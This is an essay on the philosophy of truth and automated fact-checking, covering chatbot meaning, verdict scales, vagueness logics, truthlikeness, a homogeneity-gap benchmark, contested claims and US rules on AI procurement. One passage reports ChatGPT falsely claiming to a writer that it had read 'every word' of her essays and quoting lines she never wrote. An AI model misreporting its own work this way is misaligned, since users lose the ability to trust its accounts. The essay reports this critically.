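Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-checking in journalism*, reassessed the criticisms, which concern how objective fact-checkers can be, whose standards of truth they apply, and how they handle causes. They treat these as real problems but not as reasons to give up fact-checking. They think rigour, careful presentation and engagement with the audience can strengthen it if checkers are open about the subjective parts of their work. This conclusion is sensible and also applies to programs. If a program shows the claim it checked along with its verdict, readers can see how it interpreted the original sentence and notice if they read it differently.

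### Whether a chatbot's output can be true

So far the sentences to be checked have had human authors. Chatbots now write many of the sentences that people want to check, and some philosophers deny that these sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue as follows:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have these intentions.
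3. So the output of language models is meaningless.

If they are right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is neither true nor false when a chatbot produces it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a story about Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention seems to determine what "bat" means. They add that any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect it with one of them.

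For the second premise, they point out that models learn to predict text, and that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The point about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each word starts with a generic code, which the model then refines layer by layer according to context. This lets the model connect "it" with the class in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Millière and Buckner also warn against concluding, from the fact that training rewarded models for predicting text, that predicting text is all they do. These points weaken the case for the second premise, but they don't establish that models have intentions.

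Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots have such intentions, but reject the first premise. In one example, Dr. X wants a patient, Mary, to have her medication at 6pm. It is 5pm, but Dr. X's watch stopped at 4pm. Dr. X points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives Jane the medication at 7pm. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instructions, although Dr. X intended something else. Similarly, when people say "tennis bat" but intend to say "tennis racket", "bat" keeps its usual meaning.

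Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that Dr. X at least intended to communicate something, which a chatbot never does. They could say the examples show that a sentence's meaning can differ from what the speaker intended, but not that a sentence can have meaning without any intention. But if the words and the situation determined what Dr. X's sentence meant, it is hard to see why the intention was needed. Stone and Stojnić think words get their meaning from a history of use that connects speakers, and that a system can inherit this history by processing language in the right way. Their account can also explain the story about Sita. Her sentence was about the animal because her mind selected the word for the animal, and this selection need not be an intention. On balance, Stone and Stojnić seem to have the better argument.

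They also point out that critics who accuse chatbots of "hallucination" (fabricating output) assume that the output means something. A made-up quotation is an error only if the chatbot's sentence is about what somebody wrote.

In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha gives a different reason for doubt. Truth belongs to propositions, but models represent meaning at the level of tokens, the words and fragments of words they process. Mácha argues that models therefore contain nothing that could be true or false, and that this is the main reason they hallucinate. Even a model trained only on true sentences could combine them into new falsehoods. Mácha proposes building simple propositions into the model's basic representations.

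This view allows the output itself to be false, and Mácha describes hallucinations as false statements. If the view is correct, people can check what a chatbot writes, but they shouldn't expect the chatbot to have a reliable internal sense of whether it is true. Whether chatbots have such a sense is an empirical question. The fact that models process tokens doesn't show that they lack one, since brains process electrical signals and people still have beliefs that are true or false.

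### Checking the claim that a reader takes away

Even if chatbot output is meaningless, readers can assess the claims they take from it, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that bats can, the reader will naturally take "bat" to mean the animal and may learn something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" because the reader is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer.

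Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, build the reader's interpretation into a formal test. Let h be the user's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_AI(h) is the set of propositions that a person would take from the chatbot's output, and P_human(h) is the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. The output passes if everything in the first set is also in the second:

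> P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Anything in the first set but not the second is a hallucination. It may still be true by luck, and a claim that passes may be false if the reliable sources are wrong, so this is a test of support rather than truth. The framework also shows how ambiguity limits what a chatbot can answer. If people in many cities type "When does the library close?" and the chatbot can't tell where they are, it can safely say only what is correct for all of them, which could be little more than "it depends on the library".

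For most output, these philosophical views lead to the same procedure, which is to write down the claim a reasonable reader would take away and check it. But for Stone and Stojnić, the verdict can apply to the chatbot's own sentence, and a reader who takes the sentence differently may have misread it. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the verdict applies only to the reader's interpretation. If two readers take an ambiguous answer in different ways, neither has misunderstood it, and a checker should judge each reading separately.

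A human author can often help with this, and many fact-checkers contact the person who made a claim before rating it. Asking a chatbot about its own output is less useful. In a 2025 exchange that Stone and Stojnić discuss, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was reading the essays she had sent. It answered that it was reading "every word" and quoted some lines, but it had not retrieved the essays, and the lines weren't hers. Newer systems may do this less often, but a chatbot's explanation of its earlier answer still needs to be checked.

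## Choosing a verdict scale for partly true and vague claims

Once a checker has written out what "Crime doubled after the mayor cut the police budget" claims, it still has to choose a label. Neither "true" nor "false" tells readers much about a post that is nearly right about robberies and wrong about crime as a whole, so many fact-checkers use labels in between. PolitiFact defines the six on its Truth-O-Meter roughly like this:

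| Label | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

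PolitiFact presents these as levels of truthfulness, but statements end up in the middle of the scale for very different reasons.

### What "half true" can mean

Some statements combine a true part with a false one. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, an advertisement for Barack Obama said that Mitt Romney and Paul Ryan had both backed proposals to outlaw abortion even in cases of rape or incest. Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founding editor, explains that the site rated the claim Half True because it was accurate for Ryan but not for Romney. In ordinary logic the claim is false, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true.

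Other statements contain a vague word. Suppose Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is tall" has no false part and leaves out nothing important, but "tall" has no clear boundary, and Alan's height is a borderline case.

A clearly false claim can be closer to the truth than a vague claim that is more or less true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* illustrates this with "Alan is 178 cm tall", which is precise but wrong by a centimetre. Not every wrong figure is this close, though. *A flurry of Half Trues* (Moorhead, 2012) describes Obama's claim that the typical family's income fell by 6% from 2000 to 2008. The White House had cited figures for 2000 to 2010, but that alone doesn't show how far off the claim was.

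A statement can also be true and still mislead. A Romney advertisement said that Obama had passed up seven chances to stop China's cheating. PolitiFact rated it Half True because Obama had chosen not to act on currency manipulation but had acted on trade in other ways. Viewers of this advertisement need the missing facts, but it has the same label as the one about abortion, whose viewers need to know which half was wrong.

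### Why a probability of 0.5 is not half-truth

The claim that the coin in the drain landed heads has a probability of about 0.5, but it isn't half true. If the coin landed tails, the claim is completely false.

Probabilities also combine differently from degrees of truth. In most theories with degrees of truth, the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and B. When a fair coin is tossed, "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails" each have a probability of 0.5, and the probability that both are true is 0. "The coin did not land tails" also has a probability of 0.5, but the probability that it and "the coin landed heads" are both true is 0.5. No rule that uses only the two probabilities can give both results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* concludes that degrees of truth that combine by such a rule can't be probabilities.

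Closeness to the truth also differs from probability. We know that there are eight planets, so "there are seven planets" has a probability of zero. It is still closer to the whole truth than "there are zero or more planets", which is certain. The Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of probabilities, ignores this closeness. It is the squared difference between the probability given to a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is 90% sure that there are nine planets therefore gets the same score for that claim as someone who is 90% sure that there are nine billion. Philosophers disagree about whether one account can cover both closeness to the truth and the accuracy of probabilities. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) defends the view that it can.

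Some researchers have tried to get language models to distinguish these cases. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) has models score a statement's truth, indeterminacy and falsity separately. It predicts very high indeterminacy for "the number of stars in the universe is even" and moderate indeterminacy for the vague claim that a man of 1.75 metres is tall. Three scores are better than one here, but the indeterminacy score still doesn't distinguish unknowable facts from vague words. Labels can also conflate different cases. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), "neither" means that a model's internal knowledge supports neither the claim nor its negation, which is different from a truth-value gap.

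### Whether vagueness is ignorance

Vague words cause a paradox that philosophers call the sorites:

1. A person who is 200 cm tall is tall.
2. If a person is tall, so is anyone one millimetre shorter.
3. So, after a thousand such steps, a person who is 100 cm tall is tall.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, epistemicists reply that the second premise is false. They think there is an exact height at which people stop being tall, but nobody can know what it is. Timothy Williamson argues that how speakers use the word "tall" fixes the boundary, but the connection is too complicated for anyone to work out.

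If epistemicists are right, "Alan is tall" is either true or false even when Alan is a borderline case, and we just don't know which. A checker would then need no label for vague claims beyond "Not Enough Information". This view keeps logic simple, but even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe. It is especially hard to see how our loose use of "tall" could set the cutoff at one millimetre rather than the next. Most theorists think vagueness comes from the meanings of words, and many of them change the logic to allow for it.

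Whichever theory is right, a machine also needs to know how people apply vague words. *VAQUUM* (2025) paired images with human judgements of statements that used words like "few" and "many" to describe how many objects the images showed. Models that process both images and text matched the human judgements to some extent, but the closeness of the match depended on the test method. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) had one model, Claude Haiku, turn ten words of intensity into numbers, and found that the numbers were close together. No people have yet done the same task, so the words may simply be close in meaning in English, rather than the model being wrong.

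### Three values

In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene published truth tables that add a middle value, ½, to true (1) and false (0). "A and B" has the lower of the two values, "A or B" has the higher, and "not A" has 1 minus the value of A.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

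The tables don't determine what ½ means. Marcos, Přenosil and Egré, in *Many-Valued Logic*, mention two natural readings, "neither true nor false" and "both true and false". (Nuel Belnap's logic has separate values for these, which is useful when sources conflict.)

If we give ½ to borderline cases of "tall", the sorites no longer works, because its second premise is not completely true. But one exact height now has to separate people who are definitely tall from the borderline cases, and another has to separate the borderline cases from people who are definitely not tall. Anyone who doubted that "tall" had one exact boundary has just as much reason to doubt that it has two.

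### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic allows any number from 0 to 1 as a degree of truth. "Alan is tall" might be true to degree 0.6, and each millimetre off his height would lower that number slightly. Each step of the sorites is then almost completely true, but the small losses add up over many steps.

Fuzzy logicians disagree about how to combine degrees of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes the usual requirements for "and": the order and grouping of the parts make no difference, raising the degree of one part never lowers the result, and adding a completely true part (degree 1) changes nothing. Taking the minimum and multiplying the degrees both meet these requirements, and the minimum is the most popular choice. Taking the mean fails the last requirement, because adding a completely true part to a partly true claim raises the mean.

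The main objection is that nobody can say why Alan's degree should be 0.6 and not 0.58. Some claims are also hard to rank by how true they are. If one patch is brighter and another is closer to pure red in hue, there may be no answer to which is redder, but two numbers can always be ranked.

### True on every way of being precise

Kleene's tables, and fuzzy logic with the minimum rule, can give the wrong value to sentences whose parts depend on each other. Suppose Alan and his slightly taller brother are both borderline cases, so "Alan is tall" and "his brother is tall" each have a value of ½. "Alan is tall but his brother is not" then also gets ½, although it should be plainly false.

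Supervaluationists avoid this by considering every acceptable way of making "tall" precise, such as "at least 175 cm" or "at least 180 cm". A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise has no truth value. "Alan is tall" has no truth value, because 179 cm meets one of these thresholds but not the other. But no threshold makes Alan tall and his taller brother not tall, so the sentence about the brothers is false. "Alan is tall or he is not" is true, as in ordinary logic.

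Supervaluationism has the odd result that "A or B" can be true when neither A nor B is true. Worse, it implies that some exact height is the lowest at which a person is tall, because there is one on every way of making "tall" precise. Supervaluationists answer that this isn't true of any particular height, so they haven't accepted a sharp boundary. Their answer is consistent, but it seems to give "some" an unfamiliar meaning.

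### Closeness to the truth

None of these methods measures how close an answer of 178 cm is to the true value of 179. Karl Popper wanted a measure of closeness to the truth because he thought that science progresses through a series of false theories. Around 1960 he proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies more truths without implying more falsehoods, or fewer falsehoods without implying fewer truths. He counted one set of truths or falsehoods as larger than another only if it included everything in the smaller set.

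In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. The proof in Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, goes like this, where A and B are both false and f is a falsehood that A implies:

1. Suppose A implies a truth t that B does not. Then A implies "t and f", which is false. B does not imply "t and f", because it does not imply t. So A also implies an extra falsehood.
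2. Suppose instead that B implies a falsehood g that A does not. "If f then g" is true, because f is false, and B implies it because B implies g. If A implied it too, A would imply g. So A also misses a truth.

Under Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, a false claim can't gain a truth without gaining a falsehood, or avoid a falsehood without losing a truth. "There are nine planets" is therefore no closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) reports that Popper replied that a precise definition wasn't needed, and it calls this reply disappointing.

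*Probabilistic truthlikeness, content elements, and meta‑inductive probability optimization* (Schurz, 2021) sorts the successors into conjunction-of-parts accounts and disjunction-of-possibilities accounts. A conjunction-of-parts account can count only a theory's relevant consequences, which rules out artificial ones like "if f then g". A disjunction-of-possibilities account measures how far the situations a claim allows are from the real one.

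Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" makes one error, so its distance from the truth is 1. "Hot and rainy" allows both windy weather (distance 0) and still weather (distance 1), so its distance is the average, 0.5. The false claim "hot, rainy and still" scores 1, which is better than the 1.5 for the uninformative truth "it is hot or it is not". This seems right, but averaging gives strange results elsewhere. "It is hot or dry" scores 1.5 and "it is hot, dry or windy" scores about 1.4, so the less informative of these two truths counts as closer to the whole truth.

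Miller raised a deeper problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out. Call the weather "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or neither. With these words and "hot", we can describe every situation that we could describe before. But if we count errors in the new vocabulary, the ranking is reversed:

| Claim | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
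| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

One reply is that "rainy" names a real feature of the world and "minnesotan" does not. Another is that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions, but that makes it hard to compare theories that use different basic concepts. A fact-checker can reasonably stick to the words the public uses. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the number of errors in a post still depends on how the checker splits it into parts.

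### How the rule changes the verdict

Suppose somebody gives the three parts of the post about the mayor these degrees of truth: 0.5 for "crime doubled", 0.5 for "the mayor cut the police budget" and 0.2 for "the cut caused the doubling". Suppose also that a program divides the range from 0 to 1 into six equal bands and names them after PolitiFact's labels. The result then depends on the rule for combining the parts:

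| Rule | Result | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.2 | False |
| Product | 0.05 | Pants on Fire |
| Mean | 0.4 | Mostly False |

An author can raise the mean by adding trivial truths. If the post also said "Westbrook has a mayor", with degree 1, the mean would rise to 0.55 and the post would become Half True. Each partly true part lowers the product, so a statement with ten parts that are each true to degree 0.9 gets 0.35, or Mostly False. The minimum depends only on the worst part, so the post would still get 0.2 if crime had exactly doubled and the mayor had halved the budget. The minimum is probably the best of the three for a claim that depends on every part, but it doesn't show how much the author got right.

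The 0.2 is also suspect. It seems to be a probability rather than a degree of truth, because the evidence from similar cities makes it unlikely that the cut caused the rise. If all three numbers were probabilities, multiplying them would be wrong. The cut can't have caused the doubling unless both happened, so the probability that all three parts are true is the probability of the causal claim, 0.2.

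Supervaluation needs no degrees. Leave out the causal claim, and count any rise of at least 90% as doubling. The other two parts then have four readings:

| "Crime" | "Cut" | Did crime double? | Was there a cut? | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All offences | In cash | No | No | False |
| All offences | In real terms | No | Yes | False |
| Robberies | In cash | Yes | No | False |
| Robberies | In real terms | Yes | Yes | True |

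There is only one reading on which both parts are true, so supervaluation gives the combined claim no truth value. If the checker required crime to double exactly, even the 95% rise in robberies would fall short, and the claim would be false on every reading. If the context showed that the author meant robberies and real terms, only the last reading would remain, and the claim would be true. Reporting "one quarter true" would be a mistake, because adding a reading on which "crime" means burglary would change the fraction even though nothing in Westbrook had changed.

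A verdict that states which meaning it assumes, such as "roughly true if 'crime' means robbery", avoids much of this. Such verdicts fit well with Diana Raffman's theory that a vague word has many equally permissible ranges of application, and that a sentence using it is true or false relative to each of them. A single label is quicker to read, but readers can't tell which rule produced it.

### PolitiFact's labels as data

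PolitiFact's definition of Half True has changed, although researchers often use its ratings to test automated systems as if each label had one stable meaning. The original 2007 definition was a statement that is "accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context". PolitiFact Virginia still used this definition in January 2011, but in February PolitiFact Florida's version said "partially accurate". This change widened the label from statements that are true but misleading to include statements that are partly false.

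Selby, writing for PolitiFact Texas, announced that the label "Barely True" would become "Mostly False" after readers complained. One pointed out that something barely true is still true. Earlier ratings now appear under the new name, although their checkers chose a label that sounded more favourable.

Converting the labels to numbers creates another problem. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, collected 1,165 PolitiFact claims and numbered the six labels from 0 to 5. Averaging such numbers treats the step from Pants on Fire to False as equal to the step from Half True to Mostly True. But PolitiFact defines both Pants on Fire and False claims as inaccurate, and separates them only by whether the claim is ridiculous.

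Bayiz and colleagues also give social media posts a credibility score, which they define as the probability that a random human rater would find the post not misinformative. A post that half of all raters would find misinformative scores 0.5, and it could be either half true or completely true but unpopular.

Researchers who want only two labels have to group Half True with either the true labels or the false ones. That choice determines whether the advertisement about Romney and Ryan counts as true or false.

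### Whether language models recognise truth-value gaps

Suppose three of a clinic's five patients improved. "All the patients improved" is false, but "the patients improved" is harder to judge. It doesn't seem true, because two did not improve. "The patients didn't improve" doesn't seem true either, because three did. Many linguists hold that both sentences fall into a truth-value gap, which they call the homogeneity gap. On this view, "the patients improved" is true if all of them did, false if none did, and otherwise neither.

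Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, released a test of this in October called HomogeneityNLI. It has 100 scenarios, each about a group of four to ten people or things. Every scenario appears under ten conditions, which makes 1,000 items. For a scenario about hearts on a card, the conditions are:

| Hearts on the card | Sentence | Expected label |
| --- | --- | --- |
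| Some red | The hearts were red. | Neither |
| Some red | The hearts weren't red. | Neither |
| Some red | All the hearts were red. | False |
| Some red | Not all the hearts were red. | True |
| Some red | Some of the hearts were red. | True |
| All red | The hearts were red. | True |
| All red | The hearts weren't red. | False |
| All red | Some of the hearts were red. | True |
| None red | The hearts were red. | False |
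| None red | The hearts weren't red. | True |

Nakshbandi and colleagues gave the test to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the basic prompt, they told each model to act as a strict logician and answer "True", "False" or "Neither". The models were nearly always right in the eight conditions without a gap. But on average they answered "Neither" to both gap sentences in only 5% of scenarios, and the best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15%. The models answered "Neither" to 40% of the positive gap sentences but to only 8% of the negated ones, 84% of which they called false.

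Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Adding the rule for "the" raised the average to 11%, mostly because one model, Yi 1.5, went from 1% to 56%. Llama 3.1 got worse, labeling both sentences false in 99% of scenarios instead of 54%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 1%. Asking the models to go through the group one member at a time raised it to 14%, but two models then made many more mistakes on sentences without a gap.

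The models' step-by-step answers suggest that they correctly worked out what would make a sentence like "the hearts were red" true, but then wrongly treated "not true" as "false". When they called such a sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it as a claim about all the members of the group. This evidence is somewhat weak, because the prompt mentioned "all", "some" and "none", and a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

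The models did resemble people in sometimes overlooking a few exceptions. They accepted the positive sentence in 25% of scenarios where all but one member had the property, compared with 9% where about half did.

"False" may not be a mistake here. In an earlier study that offered no third option, 23 of 25 adults rejected both the positive and the negated sentence, as the models usually did. Someone who accepts bivalence could call both sentences false without contradiction, because "the patients didn't improve" means that none of them did. But adults often choose "neither" when they can, and a reader who learns that "the patients didn't improve" is false may well conclude that the drug worked. A system that reported "three of the five patients improved" would avoid the problem without a third truth value.

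Nakshbandi and colleagues tested seven small models from around 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how the best systems perform now. Nobody seems to have published HomogeneityNLI results for frontier models. The test uses only English and states exactly how many members of each group have the property, whereas real medical reports often leave readers to work that out.

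## Handling contested claims and deciding who settles them

A checker who reports that three of five patients improved leaves readers little to argue about. With a contested claim, informed people go on disagreeing even when the wording is precise. They may disagree about any of these:

- The evidence. Economists disagree about whether a modest rise in the minimum wage costs jobs. Better data could settle it.
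- A concept. Two people can agree on how a country runs its elections and courts but disagree about whether it is a democracy.
- A value. Two people can agree on what the death penalty does to the murder rate but disagree about whether it is wrong.
- Taste. Ann finds liquorice delicious and Ben finds it disgusting.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as democracy, art and social justice "essentially contested". Calling a country a democracy is usually praise, but people weigh the parts of that achievement differently. Some care most about fair elections and others about equality, and each side thinks its use of the word best continues a tradition that both admire. A checker therefore can't end the argument by announcing a definition, as it could if people were using "bank" in two senses. But it can often separate out a factual part. If two people stop using the word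 "democracy" and still disagree about whether officials miscounted the votes, that part of their dispute is about evidence.

### Whether these disputes have a right answer

Nearly everyone accepts that a particular rise in the minimum wage either cost jobs or didn't. Values and taste are harder.

Moral realists think there is a fact about whether the death penalty is wrong, whatever anybody thinks of it. J. L. Mackie objected in 1977 that moral codes differ greatly between societies. He thought the best explanation was that people approve of the way of life they grew up with, not that most of them misperceive moral facts. Realists reply that people can also disagree for centuries about questions that clearly have answers, and that self-interest distorts moral judgement more than it distorts astronomy. This reply shows that there could be moral facts despite the disagreement, but it doesn't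 give a machine any way to find them.

Relativists think that the truth of some claims depends on a perspective. In the crudest version, "liquorice is delicious" just means that the speaker likes liquorice. If Ann says it is delicious and Ben says it isn't, both can be right, but they aren't disagreeing, any more than two people who each correctly state their own age. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel tried to preserve the disagreement by holding that Ann accepts the proposition Ben rejects, and that neither is mistaken, because it is true from her perspective and false from his.

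The equivalence schema causes trouble for this view:

1. Ann believes that liquorice is delicious.
2. By the schema, she must accept that it is true that liquorice is delicious.
3. So she must say that Ben, who denies it, believes something false.
4. Believing something false is a mistake, so by her lights the disagreement is not faultless.

Kölbel can reject the fourth step. On his view, a person is at fault only for believing what is false from their own perspective, and Ben hasn't done that. The reply is consistent, though it makes it less clear why Ann should care that Ben's belief is false.

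John MacFarlane's version, in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), makes truth depend on the taste of whoever assesses the claim, who need not be the speaker. If Ann stops liking liquorice, she should take back her earlier claim that it is delicious, although she did nothing wrong in making it. On this view, if a chatbot said that liquorice is delicious, Ann could correctly call its answer true while she still liked liquorice, and Ben, who dislikes it, could correctly call it false, so no single verdict would suit all the chatbot's users.

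Expressivists think that someone who says "the death penalty is wrong" is expressing disapproval, not describing anything. A. J. Ayer concluded in 1936 that such sentences are neither true nor false. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, avoided this conclusion by adopting deflationism, which lets anyone who disapproves of the death penalty also say "it is true that the death penalty is wrong".

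Peter Geach's objection to expressivism concerns sentences like "If the death penalty is wrong, Parliament should ban it." Someone can say this without disapproving of the death penalty, so "the death penalty is wrong" doesn't seem to express disapproval here. But the clause has to mean the same thing after "if" as it does alone, or we couldn't combine the two sentences to conclude that Parliament should ban the death penalty. Blackburn replied that the "if" sentence expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes, roughly disapproval of condemning the death penalty while tolerating it in law. Anyone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has clashing attitudes. Critics doubt that a clash of attitudes amounts to a logical contradiction, and this is probably still the main difficulty for expressivism.

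A designer who accepts Blackburn's view can't justify withholding a verdict on the death penalty by saying that moral claims have no truth value. A better reason would be that labeling a moral claim "true" means taking a moral stand, and the designer may not want a machine to do that for millions of people.

### Ways to record a contested claim

The simplest way for a system to handle a contested claim is to abstain, but readers then can't tell whether people dispute the claim or the system found no evidence on it. Abstaining can also mean ignoring useful evidence. For example, researchers can study whether the death penalty deters murder, but a system that abstained on the whole sentence "The death penalty is wrong because it doesn't deter murder" wouldn't assess that part.

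Another option is to attribute the claim to those who hold it. "The Catholic Church teaches that the death penalty is inadmissible" is true, and anyone can check it, but it leaves out whether the Church is right. Attribution can also make a bad claim look respectable. "Some people say the earth is flat" is equally true, so somebody has to choose whose opinions to report.

A system can also report how opinion is distributed, using a survey or the disagreements among human labellers. For example, it could answer a question about moral realism by giving the share of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey who favoured it. This is more informative than a list of names, but it leaves out people's reasons, and the figure depends on whom the survey asked. Readers can also easily mistake the figure for the probability that moral realism is true.

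In *How a Computer Should Think* (1977), Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions using several sources, each usually reliable, that may contradict one another. For each claim the computer records whether any source has told it that the claim is true, and whether any source has told it that the claim is false. This gives four values: True (told only that it is true), False (told only that it is false), Both and Neither. The rules for compound claims are:

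- "P and Q" counts as told true if P and Q both do, and as told false if either does.
- "P or Q" counts as told true if either does, and as told false if both do.
- "Not P" swaps the two records, so Both and Neither stay as they are.

| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Both | Both | True |
| True | Neither | Neither | True |
| True | False | False | True |
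| Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Both | Neither | False | True |
| Both | False | False | Both |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Neither | False | False | Neither |
| False | False | False | False |

Suppose the police union in Westbrook says the police budget fell, the city accounts record no fall, and no source mentions response times. "The budget fell" is Both, and "response times got worse" is Neither. By the sixth row, "the budget fell and response times got worse" is False, because the accounts contradict its first half and no source supports its second. "The budget fell or response times got worse" is True only because the union supports its first half, and the label no longer shows that the sources conflict.

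This logic is useful because it limits what follows from a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a program that accepted both the union's figure and the city's could derive any claim, however unrelated. Belnap's rules prevent this, but they also block some useful reasoning, such as concluding Q from "P or Q" and "not P", which can fail when P is Both.

Belnap's values record what the sources said but not how reliable those sources are, so one anonymous post contradicting a thousand studies is enough to produce the value Both. They also don't record why the sources conflict. The union may be adjusting for inflation while the city is not, in which case both are right and wording the claim more precisely would remove the conflict.

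No single way to encode a contested claim suits every kind of dispute. It seems best to give a probability when the evidence is unsettled and a separate verdict for each definition when a concept is disputed. For disputes about values, attributing each view to the people who hold it and giving the main reasons on each side loses the least information.

### The US government's "truth-seeking" rule

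Somebody also has to decide which claims count as contested, and the US government has begun to set rules about this for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025 as Executive Order 14319, tells agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

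The order calls for acknowledging uncertainty where evidence is unsettled, and for neutrality or disclosure where values are in dispute. A vendor can make the disclosure by publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The order doesn't define "truthful" or "ideological", but it lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with diversity, equity and inclusion, which it treats as an ideology. Whether a country has systemic racism depends partly on evidence, such as studies of hiring, and partly on what the phrase means, so one official could judge an answer that cites those studies to be truth-seeking and another could judge it ideological. One of the order's clearer examples is an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers, which is a plain error if the user wanted a historical picture.

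In December 2025, the budget office issued a memo on how agencies should apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. They must ask vendors for a way to report outputs that break the principles, and for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training and test scores. They may also ask for results from paired prompts on political topics, and for the system prompt's instructions on how to respond when information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". Because agencies mostly judge a developer's documents, they don't need a list of correct answers. The memo will lapse after two years unless the office extends it.

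The wording of the rule now varies between contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on the principles in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, introduced a contract clause on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version mostly dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgements and the term "unbiased AI principles", to which several commenters had objected. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must still acknowledge uncertainty. But the government may run automated tests for truthfulness, bias and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases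 Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

A day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon gave buyers template contract language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

### How laboratories measure even-handedness

Developers also have rules for contested topics, and these affect far more conversations. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks Claude to stay factually accurate, avoid volunteering political opinions, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to argue for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would accept. OpenAI's published rules include a principle called "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI says means that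 models should be objective by default and should not steer users with an agenda.

Both companies test for this automatically. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that differs from Anthropic's in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 prompts on 100 topics |
| Design | The same kind of request from two opposing sides | Five questions per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative |
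| What the grader looks for | Equal depth and helpfulness; opposing views; refusals | Dismissing the user; amplifying the user's slant; giving personal opinions; one-sided coverage; refusals |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |

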